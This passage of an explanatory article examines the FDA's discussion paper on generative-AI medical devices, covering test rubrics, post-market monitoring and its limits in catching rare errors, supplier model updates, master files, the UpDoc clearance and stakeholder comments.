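Scoring rubrics fill part of the gap. For each test X-ray, a panel of radiologists could list the findings a draft must mention and the statements it must not contain. This rubric would be a specification for that X-ray, and more informative than the label "pneumothorax". But 2,000 rubrics cover only 2,000 X-rays. Banks and Ashmore's proposal to treat training data as requirements had the same weakness.

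The manufacturer would also need a reason for its pass mark. It could begin with the hazards, as AMLAS recommends, and write separate inputs for the most dangerous errors, such as missing a large pneumothorax, naming the wrong side of the body or inventing a finding. It could then set a maximum rate for each type of error, based on the harm that error might cause. Clumsy but harmless drafts would need no such limit. This approach would answer Lenz's objection for errors somebody has thought of, and the FDA could reasonably have put it in the paper. Experts would still have to judge whether a whole draft is good enough.

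### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model.

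Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the model on one group of patients, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring can reveal failures that no earlier study would have predicted. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services for such devices, but its argument about one version and one group is sound. For example, the Epic sepsis model looked much worse in Michigan than its fact sheet suggested.

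Sampling, however, finds rare errors slowly. Suppose 100 hospitals each use the report writer on 50,000 X-rays a year, and one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake. The hospitals would receive about 500 such drafts a year. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 random drafts a month, they would have roughly a 10% chance of finding at least one of them in any month. On average, they would take ten months to find the first, and hospitals would have received more than 400 by then. A test of a few thousand drafts before sale could easily miss the mistake too, but no patient's care would depend on those drafts.

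The report writer offers a better source of data. If a radiologist corrects and signs every draft, the manufacturer can collect the corrections and look for patterns. This would cost little and cover every patient, but it would miss errors the radiologists didn't notice. A device that advises patients at home produces no such record, so the exchange is much harder to justify there.

It is also uncertain whether the FDA would do this. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software from review. Relying on it for less predictable devices would therefore make sense only if manufacturers and hospitals first monitored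 devices much better than they do now.

### When the supplier changes the model

A manufacturer whose device sends each X-ray to a foundation model on a supplier's computers may be unable to record the model's exact version, as IEC 62304 requires, because the supplier can replace the model overnight. The device would then behave differently even though the manufacturer had changed nothing.

A predetermined change control plan can't easily cover such a change, since the manufacturer would have to describe it in advance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out the same difficulty for changes to prompts and to the sources a device retrieves information from. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls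 for changes in general, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

The simplest protection is a contract that keeps the device on one version of the model until the manufacturer has tested the next. Without such a contract, the manufacturer has to detect changes itself. Innolitics has proposed running a performance test every night. Suppose the test has 500 questions and the device normally gets about 20 wrong. An update that doubled this to 40 would be easy to notice. But if the update harmed only the advice for pregnant patients, and only five questions concerned them, getting all five wrong would raise the total only to about 25, which could happen by chance on an ordinary night. To detect that harm, the manufacturer would have to track that group separately, with more than five questions.

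The FDA's other idea is a voluntary "master file". The developer of a foundation model would send the agency confidential information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and its results for different groups, along with a commitment to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file, with permission, in its own submission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA confidential information to use in reviewing another company's drug.

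A master file would spare manufacturers from each submitting the same information about the model, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe. It would help the FDA's reviewers more than the manufacturers' risk analysts, who might never see the contents. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns little from medical devices may decide that a file is not worth the effort.

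### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. However, Innolitics says that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281), uses a language model. According to Innolitics, the model talks with the patient, a fixed protocol determines what happens, and a clinician supervises.

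Both statements could be true if the department does not count a device as generative when a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. That distinction would be reasonable for judging risk, but would confuse anyone trying to find out whether a cleared device contains a language model.

UpDoc, as Innolitics describes it, is an example of containment. A tester can check its protocol in the same way as the pump's overdose limit, but the language model still has to give the protocol the right information. In a hypothetical device that adjusted insulin doses, a patient might say "one-eighty" and the model might record a blood sugar of 118. The protocol would then work as specified but calculate the dose from the wrong number. The device could reduce this risk by repeating the recorded number and asking the patient to confirm it, a step that engineers can specify and test.

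Several fully generative products are at earlier stages. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to the chest X-ray features from Aidoc and the Radiology Partners subsidiary, which brings closer contact with the agency during development but is not permission to sell. A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. TEMPO resembles the exchange in the discussion paper, so its results may be the first practical evidence on whether that exchange works.

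Other products stay outside the FDA's review. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said this needed no FDA submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements. General chatbots also fall outside its oversight, although many people ask them about their health. The strictest rules may therefore apply to the products their makers have tested most carefully.

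### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes of the grid but wants objective criteria and examples for placing a device on them. Without these, it warns, manufacturers could describe similar devices slightly differently and face very different FDA requirements. It also opposes treating every function for patients as riskier, because information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment differs from an instruction to change a dose now. Both points seem fair, though the Chamber's members would also benefit from lighter requirements.

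Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned with responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This is convincing for errors in the model, which a doctor cannot inspect, but less so when a hospital uses a report-writing device on children and the manufacturer built it for adults.

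*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the manufacturers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to market for generative products.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the FDA was still planning its policy. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on learned models led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the first devices the FDA authorises will probably show manufacturers what it expects, as happened with change control plans.
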